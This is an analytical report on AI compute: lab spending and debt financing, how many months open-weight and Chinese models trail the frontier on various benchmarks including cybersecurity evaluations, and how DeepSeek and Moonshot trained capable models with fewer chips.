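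According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Axios, OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced investors' demand for its shares by April, while Anthropic's caution had shown them it was disciplined. By the third quarter, the gap in spending had narrowed a great deal. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, so Anthropic's $10 billion was about 80% of that. Anthropic's success came first and paid for much of the compute. We don't know whether it could have stayed ahead without buying more, because it did buy more.

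### The liabilities of a large stock

Chips lose their competitive value quickly. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a company that bought nothing that year ended it with about a third of its former share. The size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 1 held the record when it opened, but was being rented out less than two years later. It still earns a high rent because chips are scarce. If the shortage ended, rents would probably fall first for older chips.

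Failed training runs are another liability, though there is little evidence of what they cost because developers rarely publish their failures. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in favour of a closed one. As a rough estimate, a failed run that occupied all of Colossus 2 for three months would waste about $1.8 billion, if the site's cost is spread over five years. Meta could easily afford that, but the lost time would do more damage. Effective compute at the frontier is growing 13-fold a year, so a developer that loses three months falls behind by a factor of 1.9, as if it had lost almost half of its chips.

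Debt has grown faster than any other liability. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), lenders came to supply nearly all of that sum. They committed $34.5 billion to a separate company, which buys Google-designed chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments service the debt. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, and the unguaranteed part pays 8.5%. Another $15.2 billion of debt finances five data centres, and Google guarantees part of the rent.

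Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Investors became more doubtful that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, and Nvidia lost more than $440 billion in market value, according to Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout*. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), a Reuters article in The Korea Times, reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents chips to AI developers, rose to a record. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American data centre capacity expected in 2028.

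Three weeks later the Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making stress in one area more likely to spread to another. The Bank estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026 (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, Reuters). That is more than double the previous year's amount and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

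Anthropic's arrangements are "circular" because Broadcom and Google profit when Anthropic uses more of their chips and also guarantee much of the debt used to buy them. If Anthropic's revenue fell far short, they could lose a customer and have to cover its debts at the same time. Lenders who had treated these guarantees as safe might then charge every AI developer more.

Funding has continued so far. The Bank found that some private credit funds had become more selective about data centre deals, but SpaceX had raised $32 billion of debt for chips only a week earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks*. Some companies could withstand a downturn much better than others. Meta's capital spending in the third quarter exceeded the cash from its operations by $2.1 billion, but it held $82 billion in cash and securities. OpenAI and Anthropic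 have no older business to rely on, so a long slump in AI revenue would threaten their compute plans sooner than Meta's or Google's.

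## How far behind are developers with less compute?

In 2026, the best models from developers with less compute were roughly two to ten months behind the frontier, depending mostly on the test used. The gap was usually two to six months on benchmarks with published questions and up to ten months on private benchmarks.

Few companies disclose how much compute they have, so these estimates instead compare open-weight models with closed ones, or Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons overlap. But Amazon and Meta have also released open-weight models, and neither is short of chips. The Chinese figures are therefore a better guide to what a developer with less compute can do.

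### Looking backward

Most estimates take a follower's model and measure how much earlier a frontier model reached the same level. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

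A lag measured like this grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better, and then it drops. Its average over time is therefore longer than the lag at release:

average lag ≈ lag at release + half the time between releases

If a developer's models lag by 64 days at release and it releases a new one about every 100 days, roughly the interval between Moonshot's last two flagship models, its average lag would be 114 days, or almost four months.

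Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models that took different tests on one scale. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. In its simplest form, the relation is

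expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the observed scores together.

Because the abilities are estimates, the measured lag depends on how we define catching up. Edwards and Emberson counted an open-weight model as matching an older closed one if its estimated ability was higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the data. When they required its best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

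Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It again compared models day by day, and treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point. From January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at only three months. Meta probably accounts for part of the difference, since its Llama 3.1 405B was just 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024, by Raschka's count. Different rules for deciding when two models are equal may explain some of the rest.

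### Looking forward

A backward-looking lag doesn't tell us how long a follower will need to reach today's frontier. If both sides improve at steady speeds, the two lags are

backward lag = gap in points / leader's speed

forward lag = gap in points / follower's speed

Edwards and Emberson found an average gap of 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year and Moonshot's by about 14. At those rates, Anthropic would take about four months to gain 8 points and Moonshot about seven.

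In July 2026, scaling01 calculated both lags for Kimi K3, which Moonshot had just announced. K3's preliminary ECI score fell between those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, released 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier. For the forward lag, scaling01 estimated when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April and offered only to selected organisations. If the overall Chinese trend continued, they would match it in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement. Based on Moonshot's trend alone, the lag would be 8.6 months.

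On at least one index, Moonshot caught up faster than that. scaling01 put Claude Fable 5 within a point of Mythos Preview, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has since passed Fable 5 on the index that Raschka uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. However, this comparison mixes two indexes, and Kimi K3 had also looked closer to the frontier on the index Raschka uses than on the ECI.

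### Models that developers hold back

Release dates understate the leaders' advantage when leaders keep finished models to themselves for longer than followers do. What matters for research is when each developer had a model of a given quality:

lag in development = lag in release + leader's delay − follower's delay

Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The public had to wait until Fable 5 was released in June. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days before that release. If a follower released its model four months after Fable 5, and a month after finishing training, it would be almost seven months behind in development.

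Edwards and Emberson also warn that their figure is probably too low whenever closed developers have better unpublished models. Raschka's choice of dates slightly overstates the lag, because he uses the date when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and Moonshot had already offered the model as a service.

However, delays between training and release are not new. OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 on the ECI came in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 was released but 21 months after OpenAI finished training it. Judging by these two examples, longer delays at the leading companies can't explain why the gap has narrowed since then.

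### Public and private tests

Public test questions may end up in training data. Even if they don't, a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble them, which raises the score more than the model's general ability. Private tests reduce this problem, and followers are further behind on them.

In 2026, Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs a private benchmark of machine-learning tasks, compared how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on nine public and eight private benchmarks. Ihle set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross each threshold. About 110 crossings gave a current lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

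The figure from private tests could be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faults in the setup can lower the scores. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. But Ihle suspects that the gap in real work is even larger, because companies with many business customers learn from how people use their models and depend less on benchmarks.

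In October 2026, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of the weight came from private questions or hidden answers. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. The closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, and the open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46.

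| Test in the new index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Closed model compared |
|---|---|---|
| HLE-Diamond | 37% | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 34% | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Kimi also had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, so it was not behind on everything. Secrecy was also not the only change to the index. The new version gives more weight to practical tasks that a model carries out as an agent, and its points are not equivalent to points on the old version. Still, the models were the same before and after the change, and the old index had made the gap look almost closed. The gap on the old index was 6 points in April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and 3 in July, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind on the new index, as EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s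 Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports.

The choice of index mattered even before this. In July, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index, about a third of its lag on the ECI. At the time, agent tasks and short coding problems made up more than half of the Intelligence Index's weight, and Kimi K3 was particularly good at these. Moonshot had reported results on 35 benchmarks, but none tested long documents or cybersecurity.

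DeepSeek's R1 is another example. By Raschka's measure, it was 130 days behind when it was released in January 2025, which is exactly the time since OpenAI had released o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues used different tests and found R1 12 points behind at that time. In their results, DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May, 8.5 months after o1-preview. DeepSeek therefore took between about four and more than eight months to match the first reasoning model, depending on the measure.

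These comparisons also assume that the follower's model runs on a large cluster. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla, which advocates open models, put the best open-weight model that fits on one server 10 points below the best overall, and the best that fits on a single chip 23 points below. The usual figures therefore greatly understate the gap for someone who runs a downloaded model on modest hardware.

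### The lag in cybersecurity

Governments follow the lag in cybersecurity closely because it gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same skills and remove its safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in the institute's unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025.

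The two ends of the range come from different kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also let models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, in a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

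AISI considers the network exercises weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it may slightly underestimate them. A long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, compared with $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make up for some of the difference in skill by running more attempts with an open-weight model.

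The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested GLM-5.2. The center concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

By October, the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at six to seven months. Its tests differ from AISI's, so this doesn't prove that the gap had widened since July. AISI had warned that its own result might not last. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever seen, and at that point no open-weight model had matched them. Epoch AI's estimate puts GLM-5.3 at about the level the frontier had reached between mid-March and mid-April, when those jumps began.

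A model at that level can already do harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. For some purposes, whether a follower has passed a particular threshold matters more than how far ahead the leader is.

The lag outside cybersecurity and coding can be just as long. On Epoch AI's test of visual reasoning, which uses photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Open-weight models were about seven months behind.

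### Has the gap narrowed since 2023?

The gap narrowed a great deal between early 2024 and January 2025. Since then it has had no clear trend.

| Date | Follower | Lag in months | Index and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | First Chinese model to pass GPT-4 | 14 | ECI, Epoch AI |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 2.3 | Progress Index, Raschka |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 4.3 | Progress Index, Raschka |
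| December 2025 | Best Chinese model | 8 | ECI, from Epoch AI's data |
| January–May 2026 | Best open-weight model, on average | 4 to 6 | ECI, Edwards and Emberson |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | ECI, scaling01 |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.1 | Progress Index, Raschka |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.1 | Progress Index, Raschka |

The Progress Index, described in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, estimates general capability with the same kind of statistics as the ECI. It gives shorter lags than the ECI, so the low figure for November isn't good evidence that the gap has narrowed recently.

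The 14-month lag of 2024 was also exceptional. GPT-4 stayed at the frontier longer than any other model Epoch AI has tracked, and the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months. OpenAI's American competitors also took a long time to pass GPT-4. A comparison that starts with the 2024 lag will show followers catching up even if little has changed since.

Researchers disagree about whether the lag grew or shrank in the later period. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used Artificial Analysis scores and found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. In Ihle's data, the lag was smallest around the release of R1, only a few weeks after V3, and has grown since on both public and private benchmarks. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the recent trend from a peak in yaroslavvb's data and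 from a low in Ihle's. The tests also differ, and yaroslavvb's data end before Artificial Analysis moved to mostly private questions.

Cloutier and colleagues report that open-weight models have caught up faster with each new type of model. By their count, open-weight models needed 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers regard as the start of the era of agents. The time has roughly halved with each generation, but there have been only three. The 4.8-month figure also depends on which model is chosen as the starting point. GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, kept its lead for six months.

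Mozilla's estimate is even more favourable to followers. Mozilla found that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, but that the length of task they can complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about a year. But on the ECI, scaling01's trend lines for China and the United States never meet.

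The difference in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant, because the frontier now moves faster. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that the model was about six months behind, less than its predecessors were, but added that "the months are denser now". In Raschka's figures, the frontier reached Ergo's score of 323 in June 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 in September. By early December it had reached 368, a gain of about 31 points in three months, roughly twice the gain of the previous three.

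A tenfold compute gap alone would put followers about 11 months behind. They are clearly closer than that on public benchmarks, but on private ones they trail by eight to ten months. Counting the models that leaders hold back would account for most of the difference between that lag and the predicted 11 months. If private tests measure real ability better, developers with less compute have overcome much less of their disadvantage than public scores suggest.

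## How did DeepSeek and other Chinese developers do more with fewer chips?

DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, with about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. It did this mainly by using a small part of the model for each token and by keeping its chips' idle time low. But developers with far more chips can use the same methods, and by 2026 the leading Chinese developers were also scaling up.

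### What each technique saves

The largest saving comes from the mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary "dense" Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has many small networks, called experts, in each layer, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), most layers of V3 send each token to 8 of 256 specialised experts, plus one that all tokens share. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

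Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training V3 takes 250 billion operations per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, takes 2,448 billion, almost ten times as many.

A dense V3 would take 18 times as much compute per token, but it would probably also be a better model, so the real saving is less than 18-fold. Published estimates of the saving from such designs vary widely. A mixture-of-experts model also needs enough memory for all its parameters, including those it rarely uses. DeepSeek spreads V3 across units of 32 chips to process users' prompts, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

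Some experts can become much busier than others, leaving the chips that hold the less busy ones idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias. After every training step, it lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised that of underused ones, so the router shifted later tokens toward the underused experts.

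DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention saves memory. While a Transformer generates text, it stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. This store grows with the text and limits how many users a chip can serve at once. Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values into one short vector per token. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A text of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up about 7 gigabytes instead of 52, and each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

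DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit. This halves the memory for the parameters and in theory doubles the speed, but rounding errors can ruin a long training run. DeepSeek limited these errors by scaling small groups of numbers separately, so an extreme value could distort only its own group. It also moved running totals to more precise circuits at short intervals and kept the most sensitive parts of the model in 16 or 32 bits. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

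Communication was a particular problem because DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. Moving data between servers took about as long as the calculations, so doing one after the other would have roughly doubled the training time. DeepSeek wrote software that did both at once, and limited each token to experts on at most four servers to reduce the data sent between them.

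The last major technique, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. To decide which answers to reinforce, a developer has to know how good an answer the model would normally give. The standard method trains a second model, called a critic, to predict this. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with each other:

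advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model answers a math problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely.

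GRPO doesn't use a critic, so the developer keeps two copies of the model in memory instead of three, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). But GRPO usually needs many more answers per question, and the extra inference offsets some of the benefit of using less memory.

### Where the $5.6 million comes from

The rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives V3's pre-training compute:

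6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s and needed 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so pre-training took 54 days. It then multiplied all the chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2:

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
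| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours are believable. Dividing the pre-training compute by the chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, or 35% of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That is slightly below the typical 40% for an H100, even though DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic, which can be twice as fast. V3 was therefore cheap to train because it needed few operations. DeepSeek's engineering seems mostly to have made up for a complicated model and slow connections between chips.

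DeepSeek wrote that the figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, data and any runs that failed before the final one, which went smoothly. V3 learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series during post-training, and the 5,000 chip-hours in the table are far too few to include training that model.

The rental price also does not show what it costs to own the hardware. A cluster of 2,048 chips would cost about $67 million if the capital cost per chip were the same as the cost per H100-equivalent at SpaceX's Colossus 2. If V3's final run took the same share of research and development compute as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek spent between $24 million and $56 million on that compute in total.

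The $5.6 million figure can still be correct, but it covers one training run. Readers can reasonably compare it with the reported cost of up to $100 million for training GPT-4, but not with a company's annual budget.

### R1 and o1

DeepSeek turned V3's base model into R1 for even less. It trained R1-Zero, an experimental version, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours and then R1 itself for about 80 hours, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Preparing the data took another 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000, or $294,000 at the same rental price. The total again excludes experiments, which DeepSeek ran on older chips with a model of 30 billion parameters.

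Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including its base model, and makes a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. For the o1 figure, it assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training. The tenfold difference therefore comes almost entirely from the base models, V3 and GPT-4o, and doesn't show that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning was more efficient than OpenAI's.

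### Did V3 beat the trend?

Whether V3 was ahead of the trend depends on the model we compare it with. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and two rates of software progress: threefold a year (the common estimate) and tenfold a year (Anson Ho's best guess).

| Compared with | Released before V3 by | V3's saving in compute | Expected at 3× a year | Expected at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
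| GPT-4 | 21 months | 6× | 7× | 56× |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 months | 12× | 2× | 4× |

V3 was clearly better than the original GPT-4, so the first row understates DeepSeek's progress. GPT-4o is a closer match. It scored 95.5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used for models of that period, and V3 scored 94.1. Compared with GPT-4o, V3 was three to six times better than the trend.

But that comparison probably overstates DeepSeek's achievement. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, not smarter. A developer with that aim may use extra training compute to get a smaller model that costs less to run. The estimate for GPT-4o is also a guess, and DeepSeek had the advantage of repeating a result others had already achieved. V3 was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but not far enough to need a special explanation.

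Most of these ideas came from other researchers, and DeepSeek's main achievement was to refine them and make them work together at a large scale. Google researchers had published large mixture-of-experts models by 2021, and other groups had already trained smaller models with 8-bit arithmetic.

Developers with the most compute publish so little about their best models that outsiders can't easily tell how quickly they adopted DeepSeek's refinements. *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a mixture-of-experts model. OpenAI released it in August 2025, eight months after V3, but may have used the design long before then. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so they probably didn't give it a lasting advantage over anyone who wanted to use them.

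### From saving compute to scaling up

The copying is much easier to follow among Chinese developers. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025), released seven months after V3, has a similar design with the same form of attention. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) explains that K2 has 384 experts per layer to V3's 256 because Moonshot found that adding experts lowered the loss even when training compute stayed the same. Moonshot also used a new optimizer, Muon, which is the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters during training. In Moonshot's experiments, Muon did substantially better than the standard optimizer with the same compute.

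DeepSeek then adopted Muon for V4. Moonshot in turn used DeepSeek's attention method in Kimi K3 and improved on DeepSeek's way of balancing experts. Lambert (2026) argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that this open sharing lets breakthroughs spread faster in China than in Silicon Valley, where researchers trade secrets informally with friends. Each company therefore benefits from experiments that others paid for.

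The table applies the same rule of six FLOP to later models:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
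| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last row assumes that Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. If Moonshot used only as many as it did for K2, K3 took about half the compute listed.

DeepSeek concentrated on reducing the compute and memory V4 needs to process very long texts. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the key and value memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. Training also became more efficient. V4-Flash's base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's internal tests, although pre-training V4-Flash took about three quarters as much compute as pre-training the original V3.

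Moonshot chose to build a larger model. In its technical report for K3, it argues that open-weight developers have improved post-training quickly but have kept their base models at around a trillion parameters. It predicts that if they continue, their models will converge with one another and fall further behind the best closed ones. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* contrasts Moonshot's choice with DeepSeek's plan for V4. K3 activates more than twice as many parameters per token as V4-Pro and three times as many as K2.

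Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes the model's 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2 to changes in architecture, training and data. For example, ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Three quarters of K3's attention layers instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so doubling the length only doubles the computation. But if K3 used three to seven times as much compute as K2, the extra compute contributed at least as much as the efficiency gain.

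An early version of K3 also did most of the team's work on optimising the code that runs on its chips. In one case study, K3 cut the running time of DeepSeek's attention code by 55%. This kind of engineering helped DeepSeek stand out in 2024, and AI can now do much of it. Developers with plenty of compute benefit too, since Claude Fable 5 did about as well as K3 on Moonshot's tests of such work.

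The Next Web cites a Bloomberg report that Moonshot trained K3 on 20,000 Nvidia chips in Alibaba's cloud, about ten times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. Bloomberg's sources said the chips were H200s, but Alibaba denied this. If they were H200s, the cluster could finish a training run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month at 40% of its peak speed. Moonshot also used some of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to three people who spoke to The Information. American rules bar companies from selling Blackwell chips to Chinese firms, but Tom's Hardware notes that renting them abroad was apparently legal at the time.

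Even so, Moonshot soon ran short of chips to serve K3 and put new subscribers on a waiting list. It was already planning a significantly larger K4 and looking for more Blackwells to train it. In the meantime, it released K3.1 Pro. The name and the short interval since K3 suggest that K3.1 Pro is K3's base model with further training.

DeepSeek's pre-training compute roughly tripled in the year and a half between V3 and V4-Pro, which is slow compared with the fivefold annual growth of the largest runs. Moonshot's grew three- to sevenfold in one year, so its growth is no longer slow by that standard. The final run for Moonshot's K3 may not have been very small by American standards. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, as Jared Kaplan has said, those models took at most five to ten times as much compute as K3. The gap in total compute is much larger.

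Prices have also diverged. DeepSeek charges $0.87 per million output tokens for V4, while Moonshot charges $15 for K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) compares K3's prices to those of Anthropic's mid-tier models.

A model with a low price per token can still cost more to use if it needs many more tokens. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes a study in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as an OpenAI model to get about the same result. On a software engineering benchmark, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost more in total than competing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On a test of web research, however, K3 slightly outscored GPT-5.6 Sol at half the cost. Chinese developers have therefore been more consistently efficient in training than in inference.

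### What Chinese developers say about chips

According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that the main gap with the United States was in computing resources and that any gap in talent resulted from it. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, as OKDIARIO's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* points out. Liang also had a reason to emphasise the shortage, since the investors' money would pay for chips. The funding round raised over 50 billion yuan (about €6.5 billion).

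Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA* reports that Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies. He said the company had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a twentyfold gap equals a lag of 14 months, so his figures are consistent if both sides use equally good methods. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives a wider range of 6 to 18 months. DeepSeek estimated in its V4 paper that the model was only three to six months behind on reasoning tests.

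Liang said DeepSeek has the equivalent of about 20,000 H-series chips. OpenAI had almost 90 times as many at the end of 2025. Yet at the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, all its chips together could finish V4-Pro's pre-training in 16 days. The shortage mainly restricts experiments, service to users and the size of the next model.

Liang estimated that the biggest models activate about 800 billion parameters per token, while DeepSeek's compute supports models on the order of ten billion, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026). American companies keep such figures secret, so the 800 billion figure is hard to check. Training a model that size on 33 trillion tokens would take 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about nine months on all of DeepSeek's chips.

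Liang hopes to use Huawei's chips to close the gap. GameStar's *»Nvidia schaufelt sich sein eigenes Grab«* quotes his estimate that four Huawei 950 chips match one Nvidia GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, and that Huawei is about two years behind. Training the larger model would take about 200,000 of the Huawei chips, not counting those needed for research, and Huawei had allotted DeepSeek about 16,000. Liang said he could accept paying even three times Nvidia's price and that the bottleneck was Huawei's production.

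The four-to-one ratio is uncertain because Liang didn't say whether it applied to training or inference. DeepSeek has tested part of V4's software on both Huawei and Nvidia chips, and found it ran inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as other well-optimised code. Training is harder to move to Huawei chips. Liang expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips no earlier than the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

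Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, was also pessimistic. In January 2026, he put the chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%. According to Chip.pl's *Przepaść w zasobach obliczeniowych dla AI może być decydująca*, American companies have 10 to 100 times as much compute and can use much of it for research into future models, while Chinese companies need most of theirs for daily operations. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful. He thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years might be Chinese, citing China's record of scaling up technologies such as electric cars.

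Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said at the time that the gap might be "actually widening", partly because American companies keep many advanced models unpublished. He sounded more confident in June, after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. When Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

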